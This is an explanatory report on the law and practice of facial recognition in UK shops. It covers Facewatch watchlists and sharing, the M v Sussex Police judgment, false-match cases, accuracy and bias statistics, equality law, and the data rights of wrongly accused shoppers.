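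Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026) noted in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* that the regulator had not ruled out an appeal in the days after the decision. The regulator has since revised its advice to retailers in line with the ruling, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

The tribunal still upheld findings that Bunnings had failed to tell customers properly about the scanning and to manage their data openly. It also said the company should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the risks, according to a statement by the OAIC. A UK shop in the same position would breach the duty to carry out a DPIA, even if it could later persuade a court that it needed the cameras.

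## Building a watchlist and sharing it with other shops and the police

A retailer that can justify face matching in general must also justify adding each person to its watchlist. The ICO requires a case-by-case decision, so a shop cannot automatically list everyone its staff catch or suspect. In practice, it has to consider what the person did, how good the evidence is and whether they are likely to come back.

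### How someone gets on the list

A Facewatch entry begins with a report from a client shop. The report includes a formal witness statement, which must show that an offence took place and that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the person pictured. The evidence can be CCTV footage or what a witness saw. According to Facewatch's notice, the company reviews every report to make sure it meets both requirements.

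Reasonable suspicion is close to what a police officer needs for an arrest, and far below the proof a court needs to convict. The police normally interview a suspect after an arrest, but the notice doesn't describe any stage where the suspect can answer the accusation before going on the list. The reviewer therefore has only the shop's evidence. That is enough to reject an unsupported report, but the reviewer may well accept a report from a witness who is confident but wrong.

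The notice covers "unlawful acts" and sets no minimum value or number of incidents. After an ICO investigation, Facewatch agreed to concentrate on repeat offenders and significant offences. But Big Brother Watch's *Shops' use of live facial recognition* (2024) reports that shops have listed people accused of stealing goods worth £1. Listing someone for a single theft of that size would be hard to reconcile with what Facewatch agreed, though the theft could be the latest of several. The campaign group also says an earlier Facewatch policy let shops list people for antisocial behaviour, including begging and street drinking.

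Facewatch keeps an entry for up to 12 months after the person's last recorded incident, or up to two years if the incident involved a weapon, an assault causing bodily harm, or a threat of either. Each new incident restarts the period, so a persistent thief can stay on the list for years. The company deletes an incident if the authorities find that there was no crime, drop the case or acquit the suspect, but this doesn't help people whose cases never reach the police.

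Facewatch relies on signs and its privacy notice to tell people about the system. These tell customers that a shop uses facial recognition, but not whether they are on the watchlist. To find out, they have to ask Facewatch for their data and prove who they are. Big Brother Watch says people on the watchlist often do not know why they are on it.

The UK GDPR normally requires a company that obtains someone's data from a third party to tell that person within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. The DPA 2018 adds another exception where telling the person would prejudice the prevention of crime. A company that has a face but no name or address can fairly say that it cannot write to the person. The crime exemption is harder to apply to a whole watchlist, because telling a thief that local shops will recognise him may make him less likely to return.

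### One retailer's list and a shared one

Superdrug uses only images from its own shops, so someone on its watchlist can trigger alerts only in those shops. Facewatch can alert one retailer to a person another retailer reported. Its notice limits these alerts to "a defined area relevant to the subscriber and the crime committed", but doesn't give distances.

Big Brother Watch claimed in 2022 that shops in London could share watchlist entries within eight miles, and rural shops within up to 46, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch counters Big Brother Watch's biometric surveillance claims, plans expansion*. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, responded that the company, not the shops, shares the data, and does so "proportionately by geography". A circle with an eight-mile radius covers about 200 square miles, and one with a 46-mile radius about 6,600. Rural offenders may travel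 further, which would be a reason for Facewatch to use a larger circle, but rural customers also have fewer shops to choose from. The campaigners' figures predate the end of the ICO's investigation, so they may no longer apply even if they were right at the time.

Sharing is a large part of what Facewatch sells. Fisher said that retailers acting as their own data controllers miss "more than half of all alerts" resulting from incidents in other stores (Salivio, 2026, *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts*). This does not show that each shop needs each alert, though it may be a good commercial argument. A warning about someone who attacked a cashier three miles away is useful to any shop, but it is much harder to justify one about someone who once took a sandwich from a different retailer. The case-by-case decision therefore needs to cover both whether to make an entry and how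 widely to share it.

A shop that uses Facewatch cannot browse other retailers' reports, and it receives their images only when its own camera produces a match.

### Children on watchlists

To share a child's information, a shop needs a compelling reason and strict security controls. Facewatch estimates ages automatically and chooses not to list people under 18, or aged 80 and over, unless their recorded actions show a threat to their own or other people's safety. Under this rule, a 15-year-old who steals make-up should stay off the list, but one who threatens a guard with a knife may go on it. Software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by their face, so a shop that knows or suspects that someone is a child should not rely on the estimate.

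Police watchlists can include children. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers in England and Wales, says forces should record for each deployment whether anyone on the list is believed or suspected to be under 18, or under 13. Shops don't have the same duty, but a shop's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) should address the risks to children.

### Crime reduction partnerships

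Shops that want to warn each other without using facial recognition can join a business crime reduction partnership. The ICO calls this the easiest way for separate companies to share information about suspects. Members need a data sharing agreement that defines its purposes and security standards. They should also know who decides what to share, how long to keep the information, and who replies when people ask for their data. Each shop keeps its own record of what it shared and why.

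The High Court judgment in *M v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (Lieven, 2019) describes in detail how the Brighton & Hove partnership worked. The partnership had more than 500 members, including retailers, pubs, nightclubs and security firms, and a police chief inspector sat on its executive committee. Its main function was to ban people from its members' premises.

Members reported incidents through a secure database. When a reported person reached a threshold, the partnership put their picture, name, date of birth and type of offence on a secure website and phone app. Only 239 members had access. The system removed members who did not log in for six weeks, and every six months it locked each member out until they renewed their promise to follow the data rules.

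| | Facewatch, under its privacy notice | Brighton & Hove partnership, under its 2017 and 2018 documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | A client shop reports someone and Facewatch reviews the report | Members report someone and the management committee decides on a ban |
| **Threshold** | Reasonable suspicion of an unlawful act | For a police photograph, usually three reports in eight months or one violent incident |
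| **Who sees the picture** | The shop that reported the person, and other shops when they get a match | Any member with access to the website or app |
| **How long** | 12 months from the last incident, or two years for the gravest | Usually 12 weeks for a photograph, or the length of a ban |
| **How the person learns of it** | General signs and a privacy notice | A privacy statement and a warning letter |
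| **Under-18s** | Only if they pose a threat to safety | From the age of 14, after an assessment of their interests |

The partnership gave more people access to its pictures than Facewatch does, but it warned suspects that a further offence could lead to a ban. Warning them was easier for the partnership because it often knew their names, sometimes from the police.

### M and Sussex Police

M was a vulnerable 16-year-old when the High Court decided her case in April 2019. She had convictions for shoplifting and assault and had often gone missing from home. The police said reports had linked her to more than 50 incidents of violence, theft or antisocial behaviour since the end of October 2017. Her local authority had assessed her as at risk of child sexual exploitation.

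In November 2017 the partnership banned M from its members' premises for 12 months. The police gave the partnership her name, date of birth, photograph and bail conditions, and details of five violent incidents. When she went missing that autumn, the police also mentioned in an email intelligence that she was at risk of sexual exploitation. The partnership replied that it would "distribute to members via our website".

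After M's arrest in February 2018, an order prohibited anyone from identifying her publicly. Her solicitor then found that the partnership's app showed her full name and bail conditions and described her as a "top 10" offender. The council complained that her bail conditions were also appearing on social media.

M brought her claim against the police rather than the partnership. She argued that the police's latest sharing agreement, from December 2018, did not protect her data adequately, and that some of their earlier disclosures had been unlawful. Mrs Justice Lieven judged the agreement by what data it covered, who could receive them, how the partnership trained and vetted those people, and how far it considered children's interests.

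She found serious faults in the paperwork. One document excluded children's bail conditions from the data the police could share, while an appendix to the agreement said the police would share bail conditions. The police had also produced important documents so late that she was concerned about whether anyone could rely on the safeguards in them. But she found the arrangements sufficient as a whole. Members had to sign confidentiality agreements, and security guards needed licences and criminal record checks. The scheme could work only if the guards had fairly easy access to the information.

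The judge also accepted most of the past disclosures. Guards had a legitimate need for a clear photograph of M, whose picture the partnership already had. They received M's bail conditions as part of their work, so in the judge's view the police had not disclosed them to the public. She did not accept the disclosure that M was at risk of exploitation, because there was no evidence that the police had properly considered how sharing this would affect M, even though it could have put her in greater danger. The judge awarded M £500.

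Article 8 made little difference to this reasoning. Lieven thought the DPA 2018 already required a balance compatible with Article 8, though the case law on that article supported giving particular weight to a child's interests.

The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected M's appeal against the police in January 2021. It agreed that the sharing was proportionate while the limits on the data and on passing them on remained in place. The court assessed the safeguards together and declined to "micro-manage" how the police complied, as Panopticon Blog's *Data-sharing safeguards* (2021) explains.

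The police also won their appeal about the exploitation risk. The judges held that information about a risk of abuse by other people did not concern M's "sex life", so it was not sensitive data on that ground. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police force wins appeal over sharing of information about teenager*, this meant the High Court had been wrong to find a breach of data protection law and Article 8, and there was no basis for the £500. The judges were concerned that stricter rules might discourage charities from reporting such risks. Their ruling settles how the law classifies the information, but it does not address Lieven's worry that disclosing it could have made M less safe.

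The decision supports careful sharing between shops, but a court could still find a shop's own watchlist unlawful on similar facts. Venkata points out in *Striking the balance* that the Court of Appeal found no special level of protection for children in Part 3 of the DPA 2018, whereas the GDPR expressly recognises their vulnerability. A child who sued a shop could therefore use an argument that M could not use against the police. The partnership's controls were also essential to the result, and an informal messaging group of shopkeepers would have few of them. The case did not involve face matching either. The police accepted that M's photograph was biometric data, although an ordinary photograph does not normally meet the legal definition.

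### Where the law changes hands

Part 3 of the DPA 2018 applies when the police send information to a partnership. Once the partnership has the information, it becomes a separate controller under the UK GDPR and Part 2 of the Act. Lieven J had thought that the police and the partnership could be joint controllers, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because the partnership was not a law enforcement authority, according to UK Police Law Blog's *Sharing data with crime reduction partnerships*.

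When a shop gives footage to the police, the shop is covered by Part 2 of the Data Protection Act 2018, and the police by Part 3 and the Human Rights Act. If the police use face matching, the processing must be "strictly necessary" for law enforcement and meet a further legal condition. A person who objects to both the disclosure and the search may therefore have separate claims against the shop and the police force.

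All police forces in England and Wales use retrospective facial recognition, and together they run thousands of searches a month, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*. Officers can compare a still image from a shop's CCTV with custody photographs on the Police National Database, so a shop can provide the image for a search without having facial recognition software itself.

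Platforms that give officers direct access to retailers' reports make sharing faster, but police use of them also needs controls. Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026) says an ICO investigation found that individual Metropolitan Police officers had used a similar platform without authorisation or oversight. The group, which did not name the platform, says officers had also unlawfully shared information about three children.

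### Facewatch's alerts to the police

On 3 July 2026, Salivio reported that Facewatch would launch a new platform in the autumn, after testing it with existing clients. The platform combines live facial recognition with tools for reporting incidents and preparing evidence. It would also alert the police, in four seconds on average, when it matched a serious offender entering a shop. Fisher said that a minority of prolific offenders commit most retail crime and that more of them are using weapons to threaten staff. An instant alert would let officers respond while the person was still in the shop.

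It is unclear whether the alerts have started. On 23 November, Big Brother Watch said that Facewatch was rolling out software called Facewatch Live, which lets the company send photographs to the police without the subject's knowledge. The group did not say whether this included the four-second alerts or name any force receiving them.

Facewatch had previously drawn up a template data-sharing agreement for the police, according to Privacy International's *Facewatch*, and advertised the ability to track major crime suspects "in real time". It also proposed sharing watchlists of "low risk criminals" with businesses. In *Authorities Must Act on Police Face Surveillance Network by the Backdoor*, the campaign group called for an investigation and warned that a crime reporting system could become a nationwide police surveillance network.

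Critics of the 2026 plan raised similar concerns. Charlie Whelton of Liberty called the technology "untested" and "opaque", and pointed out that someone caught shoplifting can still legally enter a shop, Biometric Update reported. Sarah Lasoye of the Open Rights Group argued that it would criminalise working-class communities without dealing with the causes of retail crime. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, worried that the planned law on police facial recognition left out private companies. In November the government promised a separate legal code for businesses, including shops (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

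Whelton's point bears on whether an alert meets the necessity test. An alert is easiest to justify if the police already want to arrest the person, or if a criminal behaviour order bans them from the shop, because entering is then an offence. It is also easier to justify if the person has a recent record of attacking staff. If they have only stolen in the past and the authorities have dealt with it, officers have little reason to come until something else happens. Facewatch's privacy notice does not define a "serious offender", though its two-year category for weapons and injuries would be a sensible starting point for a definition.

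Facewatch would send the alert under Part 2, even though it goes to a police officer. The officer would need independent legal grounds to stop or arrest anyone, and the force would have to comply with Part 3 and Article 8. This division would be less clear if the police supplied the names, because Facewatch could then be searching on their behalf. A claimant could use the "who" and "where" questions in *Bridges* to argue that the police were using Facewatch's cameras to avoid the limits on their own watchlists.

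### Tesco and Auror

Tesco's plan is much larger, but it does not involve scanning everyone at the door. In late November 2026, Tesco said it would extend specialised crime-reporting software to all its 3,000 UK stores, according to Jucan (2026) in *Unul dintre cele mai mari lanțuri de supermarketuri din lume*. Big Brother Watch identified the software as the Auror platform and said Tesco would also adopt retrospective facial recognition across those stores. According to the *Daily Mail*, the aim is to combat the "creeping normalisation" of violent thefts.

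Tesco has already tried such searches in 40 stores. Both accounts describe the national rollout as a plan, and neither gives a completion date.

Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch said facial recognition should not be used for "daily digital ID checks just to go to the supermarket". Live recognition fits that description, but a system that searches for a suspect after a theft does not. Her broader objection is that private policing systems lead shops to blacklist people wrongly. This applies to both methods, because a mistaken search result could attach one person's face to another's record.

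The main legal questions for Tesco concern the records its staff search. It needs good evidence for each suspect, a limit on how long it keeps the images, and a reason to search for that particular person. With 3,000 stores contributing incidents, Tesco could track someone across the country even if it used only its own list. If Tesco lets other retailers see its records, it will also need an agreement with them on who is responsible for what. If police officers can search the records directly, the force will have to justify each search under Part 3, and Tesco will still be responsible under Part 2 for giving them access.

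## Acting on an alert: false matches, staff errors and bias

Innocent shoppers usually learn of a mistake when staff tell them to leave. The software may have matched the wrong face, staff may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, or the watchlist may include someone who did nothing wrong. Because these mistakes have different causes, a check that catches one can easily miss the others.

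### Wrong face, wrong customer, wrong record

In February 2024 a 19-year-old woman who uses the name Sara had just entered a Home Bargains store in Manchester when a member of staff called her a thief and told her to leave. Staff searched her bag, led her out and said that shops across the country had banned her, according to Big Brother Watch's *Landmark legal challenges launched against facial recognition after police and retailer misidentifications* (2024). Facewatch later wrote to her admitting the error, but neither it nor Home Bargains would comment on her case, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Woman Mistaken As Shoplifter By Facewatch, Now She's Banned*.

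The match in Sara's case was false. Big Brother Watch, which supported her legal action, says Facewatch admitted that both its software and its "super-recogniser", the person who checks matches by eye, were wrong. A human check is a weak safeguard here because faces similar enough to produce a high score may also look alike to the reviewer.

Warren Rajah was shopping at Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, on 27 January 2026 when staff told him to leave and took his shopping. The facial recognition alert was correct, but it was for someone else in the store. Sainsbury's apologised and said the technology was not at fault, while Facewatch blamed "human error in store", according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error*. Facewatch confirmed that Rajah was not on its database only after he sent it a photograph of himself and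 a copy of his passport.

Sainsbury's said it was giving staff more training, according to Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated*. On 6 August, staff at its East Dulwich store told Matt Arnold to leave the self-checkout, although he had scanned his purchases and his loyalty card. Sainsbury's again said staff had mishandled a valid alert, and it suspended the system at that store, according to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026).

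Byron Long's case began with a false report. On 29 April 2025, a member of staff at B&M in Cardiff Bay told Long, 66, in front of other customers that the shop had barred him for stealing goods worth £75 on 9 April. Shipton (2026) reported in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*, for Nation.Cymru, that CCTV from that visit showed him paying £7 for cat treats. B&M apologised and said of its efforts to challenge shoplifters that "sadly we don't always get it right". Facewatch said that users must confirm the accuracy of what they submit, and that it had suspended the user responsible. But Facewatch also promises in its notice that every report will be reviewed, so the error had passed that review too.

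Ian Clayton, 67, had a similar experience at Home Bargains in Chester in February 2026. When he contacted Facewatch, it sent him a photograph and accused him of hiding items in a bag and stealing them. Donaldson (2026) reported for GB News, in *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him*, that Facewatch later deleted his details and told him he should not have been on the system. Home Bargains declined to comment. If the photograph was of Clayton, then, contrary to the headline, the software had recognised him correctly and the accusation was false.

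Shoppers who are wrongly accused often cannot tell whether the software or a person made the mistake. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a woman whom Budgens staff accused of stealing "loads of meat" a week earlier, although she had not been to the shop for months. The software may have confused her with the thief, or somebody may have attached her picture to the wrong report. Only the shop and its supplier have the records that could show which happened.

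Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, said that cases the Guardian reported "relate to human error" and that mistakes were "extremely rare" (Carroll, 2026, *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech*). Human error explains what happened to Rajah and Long, but it is a poor legal defence because a controller is responsible for the whole process, including the staff who write the reports and respond to the alerts.

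### Ten thousand visits a week

The number of false alerts depends heavily on how many people who are not on the watchlist walk past the camera. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visits a week, five of them by people on the watchlist, and its system detects listed people 90% of the time. The system will send an average of 4.5 correct alerts a week. The number of false alerts also depends on the false match rate, which is the proportion of visits by unlisted people that trigger an alert.

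| In an average week | False match rate of 0.1% | False match rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by people not on the list | 9,995 | 9,995 |
| False alerts | About 10 | About 1 |
| Correct alerts | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 31% | 82% |
| Share of all scans with the correct result | 99.895% | 99.985% |

At the higher rate, more than two-thirds of alerts are about the wrong person, before any human check. College of Policing guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 for most police deployments, so a shop could only just meet this benchmark and still be in the first column.

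False alerts do not affect all customers equally. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested a live system used in policing. It ran the software on recordings of 401 volunteers who had walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software produced seven false alerts, all involving the same three people. A customer who resembles someone on a shop's list could therefore trigger alerts on repeated visits.

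Operators can reduce false alerts by raising the match threshold or shortening the watchlist. In the National Physical Laboratory's results, raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut false alerts from 48 to two, but also lowered the detection rate from 94% to 87%. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory expected one false alert in 5,700 passes with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, and one in 57,000 with 1,800. These rates apply to one police system, not to Facewatch, but any system that compares each shopper with more faces has more chances to make a false match. Sharing watchlists between shops therefore increases the risk for people who are not on them.

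### What "99.98% accurate" leaves out

Sainsbury's and Facewatch say the system is 99.98% accurate. Biometric Update links the figure to the combined performance of two algorithms and a human review, but the companies do not explain in their public statements what it is a percentage of. If 99.98% of alerts are correct, the roughly 50,000 that Facewatch sent in April 2026 included about ten false matches. If 99.98% of scans are correct, a shop with 10,000 visits a week would have two errors in that time, and a thousand such shops would have 2,000.

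A useless system can have high accuracy per scan, because almost nobody who walks in is on the list. In the example above, a system that never sent an alert would miss every offender but still be right 99.95% of the time, more often than the system with a false match rate of 0.1%.

Alan Dix makes the same criticism in *Facial recognition*, using national figures. He estimates that people in the UK make 20 billion shopping visits a year, and uses Facewatch's figure of two million thefts, or one for every 10,000 visits. He calculates that a system 99.98% accurate for both thieves and everyone else would wrongly identify one innocent person for each thief, though his numbers imply two. The comparison is rough because the software looks for past offenders, who may visit many times without stealing, and because the 99.98% may not refer to scans.

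A facial recognition system's reported accuracy depends on whether the calculation counts everyone scanned or only the alerts. Essex Police's system produced 61 alerts in deployments between October 2023 and February 2025, and one was wrong. Biometric Update reported this as an accuracy of 99.9997%, which counts everyone the cameras scanned. Counting only the alerts, 98.4% were correct. Both figures describe a good result, but the second is more relevant to someone an officer has stopped because of an alert.

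Neither calculation shows how many listed people the cameras missed. The College of Policing advises that a force can measure this only by "seeding", which means adding known people, such as officers, to a test watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. A shop could do the same with its own staff. Testing in the store would be more informative than laboratory scores, because benchmarks tend to use clear, still photographs, as Tech Policy Press points out.

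More importantly, the match rate does not count the mistakes that affected Rajah and Long. The software recognised a listed person in both cases, so both count as successes. The College of Policing uses a broader measure, "application accuracy", which assesses the software together with the human decision that follows. That measure could help a shop identify errors like the one in Rajah's case, but not a false report like the one about Long.

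### Accuracy and fairness under Article 5

In data protection law, accuracy is about whether information is true. Article 5 of the UK GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Long's entry was inaccurate because it recorded a theft that had not happened. A similarity score is not inaccurate merely because the two faces belong to different people, as long as staff treat it as a suggestion. But if the shop then records the innocent customer's visit as the suspect's, that record is inaccurate.

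The ICO expects operators to be able to tell true matches from false ones, record error rates where appropriate and adjust the system if those rates are too high. Staff therefore need to log the outcome of every alert, because counting only complaints will miss customers who leave in embarrassment and never complain.

The accuracy rule fits Rajah's case less well, because Facewatch had no record of him. He could argue that scanning every customer and then letting poorly trained staff mix them up breaches Article 5's separate fairness requirement. Sainsbury's could reply that staff removed him because of an alert about another person, not because of his own data. It is unclear which argument would succeed.

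### When a guard is a real check

The UK GDPR also restricts significant decisions that a company takes without meaningful human involvement. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old rules with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant" one. An order to leave a shop arguably qualifies, because it ends the customer's permission to be there and makes them a trespasser if they stay. The argument is stronger for a ban that covers many shops or the only grocer nearby. A guard who approaches a customer only to offer help has probably not made a significant decision.

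For most personal data, the new rules allow significant decisions to be fully automated if there are safeguards. For special category data, such as face templates, a shop also needs one of two conditions:

- the person has given explicit consent to the use of all the personal data on which the decision is based; or
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and the substantial public interest condition in Article 9 applies.

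Shoppers do not give explicit consent by walking in. Paragraph 10 of Schedule 1 to the DPA 2018 allows a shop to use their biometric templates, but it does not clearly authorise a computer to exclude them. If a company relies even partly on the recognised legitimate interest ground, Article 22B absolutely bars it from leaving that decision to a computer alone. A retailer that chooses this ground to avoid weighing interests must therefore ensure that a person really decides whom to remove.

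The Act does not define meaningful involvement in detail. It requires the decision-maker to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, and it lets ministers add rules by regulation. The ICO (2026) consulted on updated guidance between 31 March and 29 May. Its existing test requires human input to be active and to influence the outcome, which already excludes some common practices.

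A guard who ejects everyone whose picture appears on the phone is carrying out the system's decision. So is a guard who can click "no match" but lacks the time or training to compare the images, or whose manager expects action on every alert. If staff almost never reject an alert, the shop should find out whether the matches are almost always correct or staff aren't checking them properly.

The ICO has found a similar problem in recruitment. According to Inside Privacy, many employers described their software as supporting human decisions when there was often no meaningful human involvement. A shop could make the same mistake by relying on the supplier's analyst, who confirms that two faces match but does not decide what happens to the customer.

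Lauren Wills-Dixon, a privacy lawyer, advises that no decision to approach, search or remove a shopper should rest on an alert alone (*Gordons' Lauren Wills-Dixon discusses facial recognition’s risks for retailers in The Grocer*, 2026). A careful guard would first compare the customer's face and clothes with the picture the camera has just taken, which might have spared Rajah. The guard would then look at the older image and what the person allegedly did.

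None of this would have helped Long, because the pictures really were of him. To find that mistake, someone had to watch the original footage or check the till records. It makes more sense to do this before adding a person to the watchlist than when they are standing at the door.

If a significant decision is fully automated, the shop must tell the person about it and let them put their side, challenge the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A customer does not get these safeguards if a guard has carried out a genuine but careless review, although the general data protection rights still apply. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules are not retroactive. Rajah was removed nine days before they took effect, so the old Article 22 applies to that removal, while the new rules apply to Arnold's.

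### Differences by ethnicity, sex and age

The National Physical Laboratory also compared results for different groups. It used a watchlist of 180,000 faces, far longer than police have used in practice, to produce enough errors to compare. The table shows the detection rate at a threshold of 55, and false alerts at 55 and at a much more lenient threshold of 40.

| Group | False alerts at 55 | False alerts at 40 | Listed people detected at 55 |
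|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.00% | 0.30% | 87.6% |
| Asian | 0.10% | 3.27% | 90.7% |
| Black | 0.54% | 6.98% | 90.8% |
| Women | 0.25% | 4.31% | 88.4% |
| Men | 0.10% | 1.52% | 90.3% |
| Aged 12–20 | 0.00% | 1.21% | 86.9% |
| Aged 21–29 | 0.73% | 5.54% | 87.6% |
| Aged 30–41 | 0.00% | 4.16% | 92.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.00% | 0.88% | 90.4% |

At the lenient threshold, the differences in false alert rates by ethnicity, sex and age were all statistically significant. Black women had the highest rate, 10.24%, compared with 0.24% for white women. The laboratory expected the rate for Black women to fall to about one in 1,000 with a watchlist of 1,800 faces.

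At a threshold of 55, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the laboratory classed the system as equitable for watchlists of 18,000 and 1,800 faces. There were only seven false alerts, which is reassuring about the number of people affected. But the laboratory acknowledges that seven is too few to reveal a difference between groups, so the result does not prove that the bias had gone. The results do show that a careless choice of threshold can turn a small problem into a serious one for Black customers, especially Black women.

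Carroll reported that earlier research by the same laboratory found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. That research concerned police searches of stored photographs, so it is weak evidence about cameras at a shop entrance. It is relevant if a shop gives the police a still image and they search for a match.

Facewatch has said that modern training data mean racial bias is "pretty much eliminated". No independent test of its system by ethnicity, sex and age appears to be public, so shoppers and client shops cannot check the claim. The ICO expects a shop to ask its supplier how it has prevented bias, and to explain in the DPIA what the shop has done to prevent it. A useful answer from the supplier would give error rates for each group at the match threshold the shop will use.

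### How the Equality Act applies to a shop

In England, Wales and Scotland, section 29 of the Equality Act 2010 prohibits anyone who provides a service to the public from discriminating against customers. A shop must not refuse to serve someone, stop serving them or subject them to any other detriment because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. The shop is also liable if its employees discriminate at work, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent them from doing so. Section 29 does not cover age discrimination against under-18s, but a child can still bring a claim about race, sex or disability.

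Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, a guard might receive an alert showing a Black man and eject the first Black man he sees, when he would have compared the faces properly if the suspect had been white. The customer would have a strong claim even if the software made no mistake and the guard did not intend to discriminate.

Indirect discrimination is a better fit for biased software. It occurs when a shop applies the same practice to everyone but puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and cannot show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. For example, staff might approach every customer who triggers an alert at a certain threshold. If they stopped innocent Black women far more often than other innocent customers as a result, a woman affected could bring a claim.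 Preventing theft is a legitimate aim, but the shop would struggle to justify the practice if a higher threshold would have removed most of the difference with few drawbacks.

The choice of stores can also raise a question of bias. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition mainly in disproportionately non-white communities, with poor photographs and badly trained users. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes some of the resulting harm to those decisions. A UK retailer with a similar pattern of stores would need to show that it chose them because of crime there.

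Shops must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. For example, staff might need to explain an alert in writing to a deaf customer, or take a customer with a learning disability somewhere quiet to talk.

These customers cannot rely on the public sector equality duty, which decided part of *Bridges*. Section 149 of the Act requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. It applies to private bodies only when they exercise public functions, which a shop guarding its own stock does not. Bridges won on this ground without having to prove that the police software was biased, but a shopper who sues a retailer under section 29 must produce evidence of actual discrimination. The shop and its supplier are likely to hold much of that evidence.

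## What a wrongly accused shopper can do

A shopper wrongly accused of theft should first ask the shop and its facial recognition supplier what data they hold. The answer may show whether the software, the staff or the original report was at fault, which affects every later step. The shopper can then have the record corrected, complain or sue. Compensation is the hardest remedy to get, and no UK court appears to have awarded damages to anyone wrongly accused after a shop's facial recognition alert.

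### Asking for the data

A subject access request is free, and the shopper can make it by email. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition support* provides templates and advises writing separately to the shop and the facial recognition company. Both have to answer, because Facewatch treats itself and the shop as separate controllers. Each normally has one month from when it receives any proof of identity it reasonably needs. It can take two more months if the request is complex.

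The request should cover the watchlist entry, the report that led to it, the record of the alert and the footage of the confrontation, and should ask which other businesses received the entry. According to the ICO's *How do we consider rights requests for biometric data?*, a company that compares people with a watchlist must say so in its reply unless an exemption applies. It doesn't have to decode the biometric template, but it must explain what the template is. The exemption for preventing crime is hard to rely on when staff have already accused the person face to face.

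The footage is the most urgent item because the shop may delete it before its reply is due. This could happen if the shop keeps recordings for 35 days and the shopper waits a week before writing. The shopper can ask the shop to keep the footage for a legal claim, under the right to restrict processing in Article 18 of the UK GDPR. Section 173 of the DPA 2018 makes it an offence to destroy requested data to avoid disclosing them.

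Many people cannot get an answer without handing over more personal data. Big Brother Watch tells them to attach an identity document and a photograph of their face, because the company will probably ask for both. Warren Rajah had to send both to Facewatch. *Facial Recognition in Shops*, on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), reports that Ian Clayton first rang the number on a Facewatch poster, but heard a recorded instruction to send an email.

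Facewatch has a fair reason to ask for the photograph. It cannot search by name, since most of the faces on its list have no name attached. The document helps show that the person in the photograph is the one asking. Without that check, an employer or a former partner could send someone else's picture to find out whether that person was a suspected thief. But the UK GDPR allows a company to demand further proof only if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, and only as much as it needs. A shopper could reasonably cover the passport number and ask the company to delete the copy once it has replied.

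### Correcting or deleting the record

Whether a shopper can have a record corrected depends on the kind of mistake. The ICO does not allow a request to rectify a match suggested by the software, because the match is only an estimate. The shopper can have a mislabelled record corrected, or a decision or opinion that staff based on the match. Byron Long could therefore demand that the store correct a report of a theft that never happened. Someone in Rajah's position has no watchlist entry to correct, although the store's incident log may wrongly describe them as the suspect.

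The company normally has a month to act. It must also tell everyone who received the watchlist entry about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. While the company checks a disputed entry, the shopper can insist that it stop using the entry, which should prevent further alerts.

A shopper can also demand that the company erase their data, for example because it no longer needs the data or never had a lawful reason to hold them. It is better to get copies first, since the report may be the best evidence for a claim. The company may keep any data it needs to defend itself in court.

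Objecting is most useful when the company will not admit a mistake, because an accusation it cannot support is unlikely to count as compelling grounds for keeping the person on the list. An objection to future scanning is much less likely to succeed, for the same reason that an opt-out register would not work.

### Complaining to the company and the regulator

Since 19 June 2026, every controller has had to offer a way to complain about its use of personal data. Section 164A of the DPA 2018, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, requires controllers to make complaining easy, for instance with an electronic form. The ICO's *How to deal with data protection complaints* (2026) confirms that there are no exemptions, so a corner shop needs a complaints process just as Sainsbury's does.

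The company must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, investigate it and report the outcome, according to the ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026). There is no fixed deadline for the outcome. Wiggin notes that the company need only take appropriate steps "without undue delay" and keep the person informed.

Shoppers do not have to use the shop's own complaints procedure, but the regulator will usually consider a complaint only after they have done so, according to Linklaters' *UK updates to privacy notices*. A shopper who goes straight to the regulator is therefore likely to lose time.

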